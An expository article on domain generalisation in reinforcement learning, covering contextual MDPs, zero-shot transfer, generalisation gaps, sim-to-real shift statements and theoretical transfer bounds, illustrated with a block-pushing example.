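# Domain generalisation in reinforcement learning: when training and test environments come from different distributions

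## Same distribution or different distributions: the two settings

Domain generalisation in reinforcement learning is the problem of training a decision-making program in one set of environments so that it performs well in a similar set from a different source. The standard example is a robot controller that learns in a computer simulation and then has to run a physical robot. Most statistical learning methods assume that training and test cases come from the same source. This setting is easier because a good score on enough training cases is good evidence of how the program will do on the test. The test environments are new to the program in both settings, but a training score is weaker evidence of test performance when the sources differ.

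### Decision problems and contexts

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The state then changes and the cycle repeats until the end of the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

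G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return. The search can take millions of steps, and early attempts can damage a physical machine, so engineers usually train in a simulator, which uses physical models to compute approximate next states and sensor readings.

In a small example, a robot gives a block one push across a level floor, and the block should slide exactly 1 m. The only action is the push speed v, and the episode ends when the block stops. Friction stops it after v²/(2gμ) metres, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between block and floor. The robot controls k = v²/(2g), so the distance is k/μ. The reward is minus the squared error, −(k/μ − 1)². If every floor had μ = 0.8, k = 0.8 would be optimal on all of them.

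A contextual Markov decision process describes a whole family of Markov decision processes (MDPs). Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the model for environments whose dynamics and rewards depend on "a hidden static parameter", which they called the context. Their example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the version that much later work uses. It adds to the MDP a set of contexts C and a probability distribution p(c) over them. The context c determines the rewards, the transitions, the starting states and the observations; only the set of actions stays the same. The definition also requires that the probability of moving from state s in context c to state s′ in context c′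 is zero unless c′ = c, so the context can change between episodes but not during one.

For the block, the context is μ. Elsewhere it may be a robot's mass, the lighting, or the random seed from which a game builds a level. Some quantities that seem like context do not fit the definition. Battery charge, for example, changes within an episode as a result of the agent's own actions, as Biedenkapp (2026) points out in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*.

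How well the agent can perform depends heavily on whether it observes the context. A robot with a reading of μ can set k = μ and hit 1 m every time, but without one it has to use the same k on all floors. Biedenkapp gives an extreme case, with a context of 0 or 1, an action of 0 or 1, and a reward of 1 only when the two differ. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot observe the context, every policy earns one half on average, no matter how long the agent trains.

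### Zero-shot transfer and the generalisation gap

To pose a generalisation problem, one picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. Kirk and colleagues call the resulting task zero-shot policy transfer: with a fixed budget of steps or episodes in the training contexts, produce the policy that has the highest expected return in the test contexts. If G(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c, the quantity to maximise is

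J(π, p_test) = Σ p_test(c) · G(π, c)

where the sum runs over all contexts and becomes an integral when the context is continuous, like friction. "Zero-shot" excludes further training in the test contexts, and it excludes any data from them. Adjustment inside an episode remains legal. The policy may be history-dependent, which means that it chooses actions from everything it has observed and done so far in the episode, so a walking robot may shorten its stride after a slip.

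Kirk and colleagues defend the restriction on practical grounds, though they concede that it may look artificial, since few engineers would refuse data from the real machine. Current algorithms are often too unsafe or need too much data to learn after deployment, so even a policy that will keep learning has to be reasonably good when it is first deployed. In high-stakes uses, where somebody has to verify or audit the policy, every later update would probably mean repeating that work.

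The usual measure of what a policy loses on the way is the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = J(π, p_train) − J(π, p_test)

A positive gap means that the policy earns a lower return in the test contexts than in the training contexts. A gap of zero is only weak evidence that the policy generalises. A policy that acts at random has almost no gap because it earns roughly the same return everywhere, and if the test contexts are easier than the training ones, the gap can hide a real failure to generalise. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test return, never in place of it.

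### The block on familiar and unfamiliar floors

Suppose that the training floors have friction spread uniformly between 0.5 and 1.0, and that the robot cannot measure it. The expected squared error of a push k is

E[(k/μ − 1)²] = k² · E[1/μ²] − 2k · E[1/μ] + 1

The density of μ on this range is 2, so the two averages are

E[1/μ] = 2 · (ln 1 − ln 0.5) = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386

E[1/μ²] = 2 · (1/0.5 − 1/1) = 2

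Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best single push:

k = E[1/μ] / E[1/μ²] = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

That is a push speed of about 3.7 m/s. Substituting it back gives a mean squared error of 1 − 1.386²/2 ≈ 0.039, or a root-mean-square error of 0.20 m. The block stops at 0.69 m on the grippiest floor (μ = 1.0) and at 1.39 m on the most slippery (μ = 0.5). Better training would not remove the remaining error, because it comes from not observing the friction.

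When the robot is tested on new floors from the training range, with μ between 0.5 and 1.0, its root-mean-square error is again about 0.20 m. On a floor with μ = 0.3, the block slides 0.693/0.3 = 2.31 m, which is 1.31 m too far. The expected return falls from −0.039 to −1.72, a generalisation gap of 1.68. The training results showed no sign of this failure, and practising on a million more floors from the training range would not prevent it, because the robot would settle on the same push.

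A shared source does not guarantee a small gap either. Imagine that the robot had practised on a single floor from the range, one with μ = 0.9. It would learn k = 0.9 and land every practice push at exactly 1 m, then miss by 0.35 m (root mean square) on fresh floors from the same range. More practice floors would cure this. It helps to split the gap accordingly:

gap = [J(practice floors) − J(training source)] + [J(training source) − J(test source)]

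The first bracket is sampling error, which arises because the practice floors are a limited sample of their source. It normally shrinks as the number of practice floors grows. The second bracket is the effect of the shift between sources, which adding practice floors does not change. When the robot that practised only at μ = 0.9 is tested on a floor with μ = 0.3, the block slides 3 m. Sampling accounts for 0.12 of the resulting gap of 4, and the shift accounts for 3.88. If training and test floors share a source, the shift term is zero by definition.

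### One environment, one source, two sources

Kirk and colleagues sort reinforcement-learning problems into three cases: a single fixed environment, training and test contexts drawn independently from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), and training and test contexts drawn from different distributions.

Classical work, including most research on Atari games, tests the policy in the same fixed environment where it trained, so a high score may reflect skill or a memorised route. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) shows how misleading such a score can be. It introduces Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games in which a program generates each level's layout, appearance and object positions from a numerical seed. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, starting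 each episode at the first level and advancing after each success. In most games the agents became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers then tested them on levels chosen at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

Procgen's standard protocol is the best-known example of the i.i.d. setting. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game (500 at the hard difficulty) and is then tested on levels from the full distribution. The training set is finite, but both sets count as coming from the same distribution because the same generator produces them. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this protocol, training on seeds 0 to 199 and testing on every seed from 200 upward. A seed's number is unrelated to how hard or strange its level is, so the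 split at 200 only separates seen levels from unseen ones.

Agents can score much worse on new levels than on training levels even when both come from the same distribution. Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Some of the gaps in their results were small only because the agent played badly on both training and test levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, reports a large gap in the game Heist, which awards 10 points for a completed level and nothing otherwise. After 25 million steps on 200 levels, agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new levels from the same generator, where random button-pressing scored 3.15.

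Generalisation can be hard even in the i.i.d. setting. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states formally that a policy typically overfits when the number of training contexts is limited, even if they all come from the test distribution. Training on more contexts is a known remedy. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents on increasingly large sets of generated Super Mario Bros. levels and found that results on 1,000 held-out levels generally improved.

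The main example of domain generalisation is the move from a simulator to a real robot, called "sim-to-real". Kirk and colleagues treat it as one large contextual MDP whose contexts fall into two groups, the simulated and the real. The task and its reward normally stay the same, while the dynamics, the observations and the likely states change. The real robot was not drawn from the simulator's settings, so sampling more of those settings produces only more simulated robots.

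*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which simulators differ from reality. Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, but real links bend under load. Simulators also simplify contact between surfaces to save computing time, although real friction varies with sliding speed. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under heavy demand and reduces the motors' torque. Varying a simulator's friction setting can't reproduce that drop. Worse, a policy may score highly in simulation by exploiting such an error, using a movement that only works under the simulator's physics.

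Aljalbout and colleagues call the mismatch between the two systems the reality gap. They distinguish it from the performance gap, |J(π, simulator) − J(π, real)|, which is the absolute value of the generalisation gap. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. If a robot carried the block to the 1 m mark instead of pushing it, its performance would hardly depend on μ, so an error in the simulated friction would have little effect. For the same reason, they hold that successful transfer does not require an exact simulator, which would be impossible to build.

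Researchers can also create two sources inside one simulator. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) scored the roughly 500 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and other features were. They trained on the least unusual 80% and held out the other 20% for testing. Holding out a random 20% would have made this an i.i.d. test. Their policy, which infers a car's properties from recent observations and actions, completed a lap of the Nürburgring with 95.9% of the training cars and 89.0% of the held-out ones. On a short rallycross circuit, it completed a lap with every car in both groups. A change of source can therefore lower the completion rate or leave it unchanged, and the training results alone would not have shown which to expect. Some of the Nürburgring drop may also be simply because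 unusual cars are harder to drive, which makes the gap a weaker measure of generalisation when the two sets differ.

### Neighbouring problems, and where the name comes from

In domain adaptation, researchers may use some data from the test environment, such as recordings from the real robot, before or during training. In continual learning, the policy keeps training after deployment, so it can learn from its early failures in a new environment.

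The term "domain generalisation" comes from supervised learning. Blanchard and co-workers first stated the problem formally in 2011, and Muandet and co-workers later coined the name, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Domain Generalization*. The motivating problem was sorting the cells in a patient's blood sample by type, which laboratories do slowly by hand. A classifier trained on past patients has to work on a new patient whose cells follow a somewhat different distribution, so each patient is a domain. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, contrast this with domain adaptation, which would require refitting the classifier for every patient. Accuracy can drop sharply between domains. Zhou and colleagues cite a person detector that was 99.6% accurate on the image collection it was trained on and 11.8% accurate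 on another.

The older usage does not quite match the one in reinforcement learning. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) assume that past and new patients are independent draws from a single distribution over patients, and Muandet and colleagues make the same assumption. If each Procgen level is treated as a domain, Procgen would then count as domain generalisation, whereas Kirk and colleagues use it as their example of the opposite setting, in which training and test environments share a distribution. Blanchard and colleagues also let the classifier take the new patient's whole unlabelled sample as input. Zero-shot transfer would allow this only for observations made within the episode. Zhou and colleagues' definition is closer to the reinforcement-learning sense, because it requires the test domain to differ from every training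 domain and does not require the domains to have a common source.

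## Stating how the test environments differ

A usable statement of the shift between training and test environments specifies which part of the problem changes and how the test values relate to the training values. "It must work in the real world" gives an engineer little to train for or test. A real floor may be more slippery than any simulated one, the camera may sit at a different angle, or the onboard computer may round numbers more coarsely, and a policy that handles one of these changes can fail under another. For a robot trained in simulation, the statement also has to list the real effects that the simulator has no setting for.

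### Which part changes

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. With state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, the probability of the whole step is a product of five factors, where the vertical bar means "given":

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o∣s) · π(a∣s, o) · p(s′∣s, a) · p(r∣s, a, s′)

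The first factor matters separately only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. A shift is a change in at least one of the five factors between training and deployment.

| Component | Factor | Example for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | p(s₀) | Training episodes start on flat ground, real ones halfway up a ramp |
| Observation mechanism | p(o∣s) | A technician has remounted the camera at a steeper angle |
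| Policy implementation | π(a∣s, o) | The onboard computer rounds the network's numbers to 8 bits, so the same observation gives a slightly different command |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′∣s, a) | The same command moves the foot further because the floor is wet |
| Reward mechanism | p(r∣s, a, s′) | The owner objects to hard footfalls, which the training reward ignored |

Policy implementation covers only the computation of the command, not how the robot carries it out. If a worn motor delivers 80% of the commanded torque, the command is the same but the next state differs, so Wibowo and colleagues class the change as dynamics. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts it in a separate "action gap" together with delays, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) also treats action as a separate source. Either scheme works if the statement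 specifies where the policy ends and the robot begins, for instance at the network's output or at the torque on the joint.

Papers also classify changes in appearance differently. Wibowo and colleagues count colours and lighting that stay fixed through an episode as part of the initial state, lighting that moves during the episode as dynamics, and only camera properties as observation. Kirk and colleagues count changes in the weather and light around a self-driving car as changes in the observation function. "Robust to observation shift" could therefore mean robust to a tilted camera or to a repainted room, so it is safer to name the change itself as well as its class.

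Robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which adding noise to a simulated runner's observations cut its return by 84%, while adding noise of the same numerical size to its actions cut it by 34%. Noise of the same numerical size may not be equally severe in both cases. Wibowo and colleagues also classified 11 published experiments, chosen as illustrations, and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

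An engineer also cannot always identify the shift from the robot's observations. In an example from the same work, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera mirrors the image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although two components have changed, and only its mirrored movements can reveal the difference. The data can also change while all five components stay the same, because a policy that improves will visit new states.

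### How the training and test contexts overlap

Once we know which component changed, we need to establish whether training could have produced the test contexts. A distribution's support is the set of contexts it can produce. In the block-pushing example, training friction was uniformly distributed from 0.5 to 1.0, and the best fixed push (k = 0.693) had a root-mean-square error of 0.20 m.

Suppose first that the test floors come from the same range as the training floors, but nine in ten have friction below 0.6. The two distributions have the same support but different weights, and the miss grows to 0.26 m. Every test floor could have appeared in training, so the training results already contain the relevant evidence, but in the wrong proportions. An engineer who knows the right proportions can use them to reweight the results or retrain. The same is true if the test floors occupy a smaller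 range entirely within the training range.

If test friction is uniformly distributed from 0.3 to 0.7, the training and test supports partly overlap, and the miss is 0.59 m. Floors with friction below 0.5 make up half of the test but contribute 94% of the mean squared error. A single average would not show this imbalance, so floors below and above 0.5 need separate scores.

With test friction between 0.2 and 0.4, the training and test supports are disjoint and the miss is 1.48 m. The usual and unusual cars in the racing experiment by Grooten and colleagues also have disjoint supports. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that in supervised learning, ordinary training fits the data on the training support and gives no prior reason to expect correct predictions elsewhere. An assumption about structure can supply that reason. For example, if a relationship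 is known to be linear, measurements on one stretch of the line determine the rest. Similarly, knowing the formula k/μ would let the robot extrapolate to the block's test frictions, provided that it could also measure friction.

An agent may get very little practice in test conditions even when the training distribution includes them. *CARL* (2021), a collection of environments with adjustable physics, includes a spacecraft-landing task in which training gravity centres on that of Mars, 3.7 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.45. If that distribution is a bell curve with no cut-off, gravity as strong as Earth's is possible but would come up only about once in 80,000 draws. *CARL* sensibly counts Earth as outside the training distribution. It also counts Pluto as outside, although Pluto's gravity is only about two standard deviations from the centre, so the boundary is partly a matter of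 choice.

### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

When environments vary in several settings, listing the range of each setting separately does not fully describe the training set. Kirk and colleagues give an example with friction f and gravity g. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two sides of a square but do not fill it.

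They then sort the test contexts into three groups. The points (f = 0.5, g = 1) and (1, 1) lie on the training lines and count as interpolation. Training included each value in (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) but never the two together, which they call combinatorial interpolation. The points (0.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 1.5) count as extrapolation because they contain values outside the training ranges, the first in friction only and the second in both settings.

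Kirk and colleagues' general definition of the middle group conflicts with their examples. The definition places new combinations inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest region without dents that contains it. Here the hull is a triangle in which f + g is at least 1.5. Their two example combinations have sums of 1.0 and 1.4, so both fall outside the hull, though inside the square formed by the two seen ranges. *Extrapolation* also has more than one meaning. In *Contextualize Me* (2022), a test context counts as extrapolation only if all of its values lie outside the training distribution, so (0.2, 0.5) would be interpolation because its gravity value was seen in training. Giving the actual ranges, and any links between them, avoids both problems.

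We can apply the example to the block to see how well these labels predict difficulty. Let g be gravity relative to its normal value and k the push setting at normal gravity. The block slides k/(f·g) metres. If training samples evenly along both lines, f·g is uniform between 0.5 and 1, so the best fixed push is again 0.693.

| Test context (f, g) | Kirk and colleagues' class | f·g | Block stops at |
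|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Interpolation | 0.50 | 1.39 m |
| (1, 1) | Interpolation | 1.00 | 0.69 m |
| (0.5, 0.9) | New combination | 0.45 | 1.54 m |
| (0.5, 0.5) | New combination | 0.25 | 2.77 m |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Extrapolation in friction | 0.10 | 6.93 m |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Extrapolation in both | 1.65 | 0.42 m |

The robot misses by 1.77 m at (0.5, 0.5), even though both values appeared in training, and by only 0.58 m at (1.1, 1.5), where both values are new. The physics depends on the product of the two values, which is 0.25 at the first point, far below any product in training. *Contextualize Me* suggests that the effects of gravity and pole length cancel out in a related case. The angular acceleration of a freely falling pole depends on gravity divided by length, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

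As a general guide, Kirk and colleagues still rank the kinds of test, following earlier work by Ke and co-workers. The ranking separates settings that have a natural order, such as friction, from those that do not, such as a choice between gravel, carpet and ice. From easiest to hardest, it runs:

1. a new value between seen values of an ordered setting;
2. a new combination that involves a seen option of an unordered setting;
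3. a value beyond the seen range of an ordered setting;
4. an option of an unordered setting that never appeared in training.

A test friction of 0.7 lies between values the agent trained on, while a friction outside the training range has training values on only one side. If the surfaces form an unordered list, a new surface such as ice isn't between or beyond the training surfaces. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to respond correctly to entirely unseen values. Handling such values takes something extra, such as prior knowledge built into the policy or adjustment during the episode.

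Difficulty also rises with the number of settings that extrapolate or combine in new ways. It falls when training covers a wider range, even if the test value is still outside it. More training contexts help for the same reason, but more practice in the same contexts soon stops helping because it adds little variety. Training on two sides of the square is especially limiting because friction and gravity never change together, so the policy gets no evidence about their joint effect. The ranking is only a partial order, so it cannot be used to decide whether five mild combinations are harder than one large extrapolation.

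Some differences between environments can't be measured as a distance. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) introduces tests in which a context value of +1 or −1 decides whether an action has its normal effect or the reverse, as might happen if two of a robot's motor wires were swapped. The control rule that works for one value is typically wrong for the other, and there are no intermediate cases to learn from.

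### Where a simulator and a real robot differ

Sim-to-real transfer usually involves many of these changes at once. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) divides the reality gap into errors in dynamics, observation, the initial states and tasks that training covers, and the definition of success. Wibowo and colleagues' list is similar but also includes the policy implementation.

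Some errors in a simulator's dynamics come from wrong parameter values. Aljalbout and colleagues note that friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and can change over time, and that wear and heat alter a robot's behaviour as it runs. Simulators also advance time in discrete steps, and the resulting errors build up over a long task. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates kinematic mismatches, such as wrong joint limits or coordinate frames, from dynamic ones, such as friction and the bending of parts. Accurate modelling can often reduce kinematic mismatches, but dynamic ones are harder to remove.

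Actuation adds errors between the command and the movement. Most simulated motors deliver the requested torque at once, but real motors lag, may not respond to very small commands and have play in their gears. Aljalbout and colleagues add that commands often pass through closed manufacturer firmware that applies its own filters and limits. According to *SILO* (2026), a study of cable-routing robots, differences between simulated and real controllers would make the simulated and real motions diverge even if the physics model were perfect.

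The statement should list timing separately. Liu and colleagues note that a command issued at time t may take effect at t + δ, and that δ itself can fluctuate. The next movement then depends on commands still in the queue, so a simulator that doesn't store them, either in the state or in a separate history, will treat every command as immediate. The delay also depends on the signal. *No More Blind Spots* (2025), which trains a two-legged robot, uses delays of up to 3 milliseconds for torque commands and up to 100 milliseconds for the terrain map. Real networks also lose messages, and a robot may respond by automatically slowing down, which the simulation did not include.

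Real sensor errors follow patterns, but many simulators add the same Gaussian noise to every reading. A real depth camera's readings get noisier with distance, and it loses pixels at the edges of objects and on shiny or transparent surfaces. Simulated camera images also differ from real ones. Simple renderers use an ideal lens without flare or distortion from fast motion, and low-resolution 3D models lack fine texture and realistic reflections.

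A policy can also succeed in simulation by doing something that would fail on the real task. In an example from *Physical AI*, the simulator counts it as a success when a part reaches the right depth in a socket, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Simulated rewards may rely on privileged information that no real sensor measures, such as exact contacts. Episodes may also start with objects at precise positions and speeds that nobody could reproduce in a laboratory.

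An engineer can express many of these differences as ranges by adding the right setting, but can't do this for an effect missing from the simulator. *Physical AI* gives the examples of a twisting cable and a soft gripper pad. If the model omits them, no choice of parameters will correct it.

Suppose the simulator assumes that the block slides with a constant friction coefficient μ, while the real coefficient is 0.5 plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. A block pushed at 2 m/s stops after 0.32 m, as it would on a simulated floor with μ = 0.63. At 4 m/s it stops after 1.08 m, which corresponds to μ = 0.75. Both values are well inside the training range, but no single simulated floor matches the real one at both speeds. In effect, the real floor has an extra parameter, the increase in friction with speed, that was zero in every training context. The simulated and real distributions therefore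 have disjoint supports, however wide the other ranges are.

### A shift statement for a walking robot

*SSR* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to cross difficult ground, publishes the ranges from which its simulator draws settings. The table below compares training with a hypothetical test in which a robot trained on those ranges carries parcels around a business park. The training values for friction, load, motor strength, delay and camera angle come from *SSR*. The other training values and all the test values are invented for illustration.

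| Item | Component | Training | Test | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | Dynamics | 0.2 to 1.25 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Covered |
| Added load | Dynamics | −2 to 12.5 kg | 0 to 15 kg | Partial overlap; extrapolation above 12.5 kg |
| Motor strength | Dynamics | 0.8 to 1.2 times normal | 0.9 to 1.0 | Covered |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Dynamics | 0 to 2 control steps | 1 to 3 control steps | Partial overlap; extrapolation above 2 |
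| Camera angle error | Observation | −1° to 1° | 3° after remounting | Disjoint |
| Depth readings from wet paving | Observation | Not simulated | Patches of missing pixels | No setting |
| Starting pose | Initial states | Standing on level ground | Also standing on ramps | Partial overlap |
| Number format | Policy implementation | 32-bit | 8-bit | Changed |
| Success | Reward | Reaches the goal without falling | Also delivers the parcel undamaged | Changed |
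| Voltage drop under load | Dynamics | Not simulated | Present | No setting |

The numbers matter because projects that randomise "friction" can use quite different ranges. *RPL* (2026), also on humanoid walking, trains with friction from 0.5 to 1.25, so a wet floor at 0.3 would be extrapolation for its robot but interpolation for the one in the table. Units matter too. *RPL* gives its control delay as 0 to 20 milliseconds, which readers can compare with "0 to 2 control steps" only if they know how long a step lasts.

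The statement should also record when each value changes. *Push the Limit* (2026), on humanoid sprinting, sets a mass offset once at startup, redraws several multipliers at every reset, and shoves the simulated robot every 5 to 10 seconds. The shoves happen within an episode, so they are part of the dynamics, not the context.

Separate rows for load and friction can make rare combinations of the two look better covered than they are. If the simulator draws load and friction independently, a load above 10 kg on ground with friction between 0.3 and 0.4 occurs in about one training episode in 60. That combination could be the usual case on a wet day of heavy deliveries, so the statement needs to include the expected frequency of such pairs as well as the limits of each range.

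The motor-strength row does not cover the voltage drop either. That row multiplies motor strength by a constant, but the voltage drop weakens the robot only when its motors draw the most current, such as when it climbs a steep ramp with a full load.

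## What can be guaranteed about an unseen environment

Every guarantee about an unseen environment rests on an assumption that links that environment to the training environments. If two real robots need opposite first moves and nothing in training reflects the difference, training produces the same policy for both, and at least one robot makes the wrong move. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* describes the difficulty of finding an assumption weak enough to hold in real problems but strong enough to improve generalisation.

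In the i.i.d. setting, training and test environments come from the same distribution, but even this guarantees good performance only on average. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that an algorithm can come within ε of the best average return that any single policy achieves. The number of training environments it needs grows roughly as 1/ε². They also prove that coming close to the best return in each environment can be impossible. Their proof uses environments with opposite optimal actions, like Biedenkapp's example with a hidden context of 0 or 1. In some such families, every policy without memory loses at least half of the maximum return on average. A policy with memory can do better if it can find out during the episode which environment it is in.

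### Reweighting the training results

The simplest guarantee for two different distributions uses the shortfall, which is the best expected return achievable in context c minus the return that policy π gets there:

Δ(π, c) = G*(c) − G(π, c)

G*(c) is the return of a policy designed for that context, so the shortfall is never negative. If no context is more than w times as likely in the test as in training, then

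Σ p_test(c) · Δ(π, c) ≤ w · Σ p_train(c) · Δ(π, c)

because each term on the left is at most w times the matching term on the right. The expected shortfall therefore grows at most w-fold.

For the block, the best achievable return is 0, so the shortfall is the squared error. In training, friction was uniform between 0.5 and 1.0 and the mean squared error was 0.039. In the test where 90% of floors have friction below 0.6, those floors are 4.5 times as likely as in training, so the bound on the mean squared error is 4.5 × 0.039 ≈ 0.18, or a root-mean-square miss of 0.42 m. The actual miss was 0.26 m. The bound is loose because it treats all the training error as coming from the floors that became more common.

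A floor with μ = 0.3 has zero probability in training, so no finite w exists and the bound no longer applies. If a fraction q of the test contexts are new and no episode's shortfall can exceed B, the new contexts add at most qB to the bound. No such B exists for the block, because the distance it slides grows without limit as friction approaches zero.

Reweighting also works poorly for a single real robot, even one that the simulator can reproduce. If training uses M equally likely simulators and one of them matches the robot, w equals M. If friction varies continuously, the probability of an exact match is zero and w is infinite. A useful guarantee then has to rely on simulators that are close to the robot but don't match it exactly.

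### Why similar environments can still be hard

The simulation lemma, a classical result, guarantees that a fixed policy has similar returns in sufficiently similar environments. Suppose that an episode has H steps and a total return between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the rewards in two environments differ by at most ξ_r and the distributions of the next state by at most ξ_tr in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The return of any fixed policy then differs between the environments by at most (ξ_r + ξ_tr)H.

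If the optimal policy of one environment is used in the other, the loss in return is therefore at most twice that amount. For a robot that takes 1,000 control steps, with identical rewards and a transition difference of 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.2. A difference of 0.001 gives a bound of 2, which is useless because the return cannot exceed 1.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, study environments that differ by about 1/H per step, where the lemma stops being useful. Their training and test environments come from the same distribution, so the difficulty they find does not depend on a change of distribution. Their first condition, Weak Proximity, requires all environments to share their states and actions and satisfy the limits ξ_r and ξ_tr. It also requires a single policy whose return from the starting state is within α of the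 best in every environment.

These conditions seem generous, yet learning can still take exponentially long. Malik and colleagues construct environments with identical, deterministic transitions, rewards that differ by about 1/H, and one policy that is exactly optimal from the start in all of them (α = 0). Each environment is easy to solve separately. The learner may even query any state and action directly, without having to travel there. Finding a policy within 1/4 of the best linear policy's average return nevertheless takes a number of queries of order

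min(A^H, 2^d)

where A is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. The environments are trees in which every action leads to a new branch. The small differences in reward are enough to hide the one route that works everywhere, and the learner may have to check nearly all of them. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ routes. The same difficulty arises if the rewards are identical and the transitions differ by about 1/H.

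Strong Proximity adds that the shared policy must be within α of optimal from every state, not only from the start. Malik and colleagues can then build a policy one step at a time. At each step, their algorithm tries every action in a sample of environments, estimates the best return still available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. If these estimates are accurate to within β, the final policy's average return is within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample needed at each step is

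n = (H²/ε²) · log(2HA/δ)

This grows polynomially with H, whereas the number of routes grows exponentially. However, the proof covers only environments that share deterministic transitions, so it excludes differences in friction, mass or any other part of the dynamics. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting. Their negative result is also a worst case and does not apply to every structured family of environments.

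### Randomised training as a latent MDP

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses domain randomisation, in which the simulator redraws its settings at random, usually for every episode. The paper models this as a latent MDP. At the start of each episode, one MDP is drawn at random from a known family with different dynamics, and the agent has to act without knowing which one. The paper assumes that training exactly finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over the family.

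They measure success by the sim-to-real value gap, which is the best return achievable in the real environment minus the return the transferred policy gets there. In the notation above, it is the shortfall at the real context. Unlike the generalisation gap, it can't be small merely because the policy does badly in both simulation and the real environment.

The analysis assumes, among other things, that the real system is a member of the simulator family and that every member has a diameter of at most D. This means that from any state, some policy can reach any other state in D steps or fewer on average. To show why the bound on diameter matters, Chen and colleagues describe a task that amounts to choosing among M one-way doors. Only one door leads to a room with rewards, and that door is different in each simulator. The agent has to guess and cannot go back, so with ten doors it gets no reward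 nine times in ten.

The remaining assumption depends on the family of simulators. One theorem requires separation, meaning that any two simulators have next-state distributions that differ by at least δ, summed over all next states, for some state and action. An infinite family instead requires smoothness, meaning that the policy earns similar returns in simulators near the real system. In the table, O marks an upper bound and Ω a lower bound, both up to constant factors.

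| Result | Simulator family | Sim-to-real value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | M separated simulators | O(D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴) |
| Theorem 2 | M simulators, separation not required | O(D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))) |
| Theorem 3 | The worst family of M simulators, for any policy | Ω(√(DMH)) |
| Theorem 4 | Infinite family, smooth near the real system | O(D · √(d_e · H · log(H · N)) / ν + Lε) |

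S is the number of states. In Theorem 4, ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real system, and L limits how fast returns change with distance. N and the eluder dimension, d_e, measure how varied the family is. N is the number of representative models needed to approximate the family closely, and d_e is roughly the number of observations that can't be predicted from earlier ones before the rest become predictable.

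If rewards are at most 1 per step, the largest possible gap over an episode of H steps is H. The gap in Theorem 1 grows only as a power of log H, so the average loss per step shrinks quickly as episodes get longer. The gap in Theorem 2 grows roughly as √H, so making an episode four times as long roughly doubles the total gap and halves the loss per step. Theorem 3 shows that no policy can improve on √H growth in the worst case.

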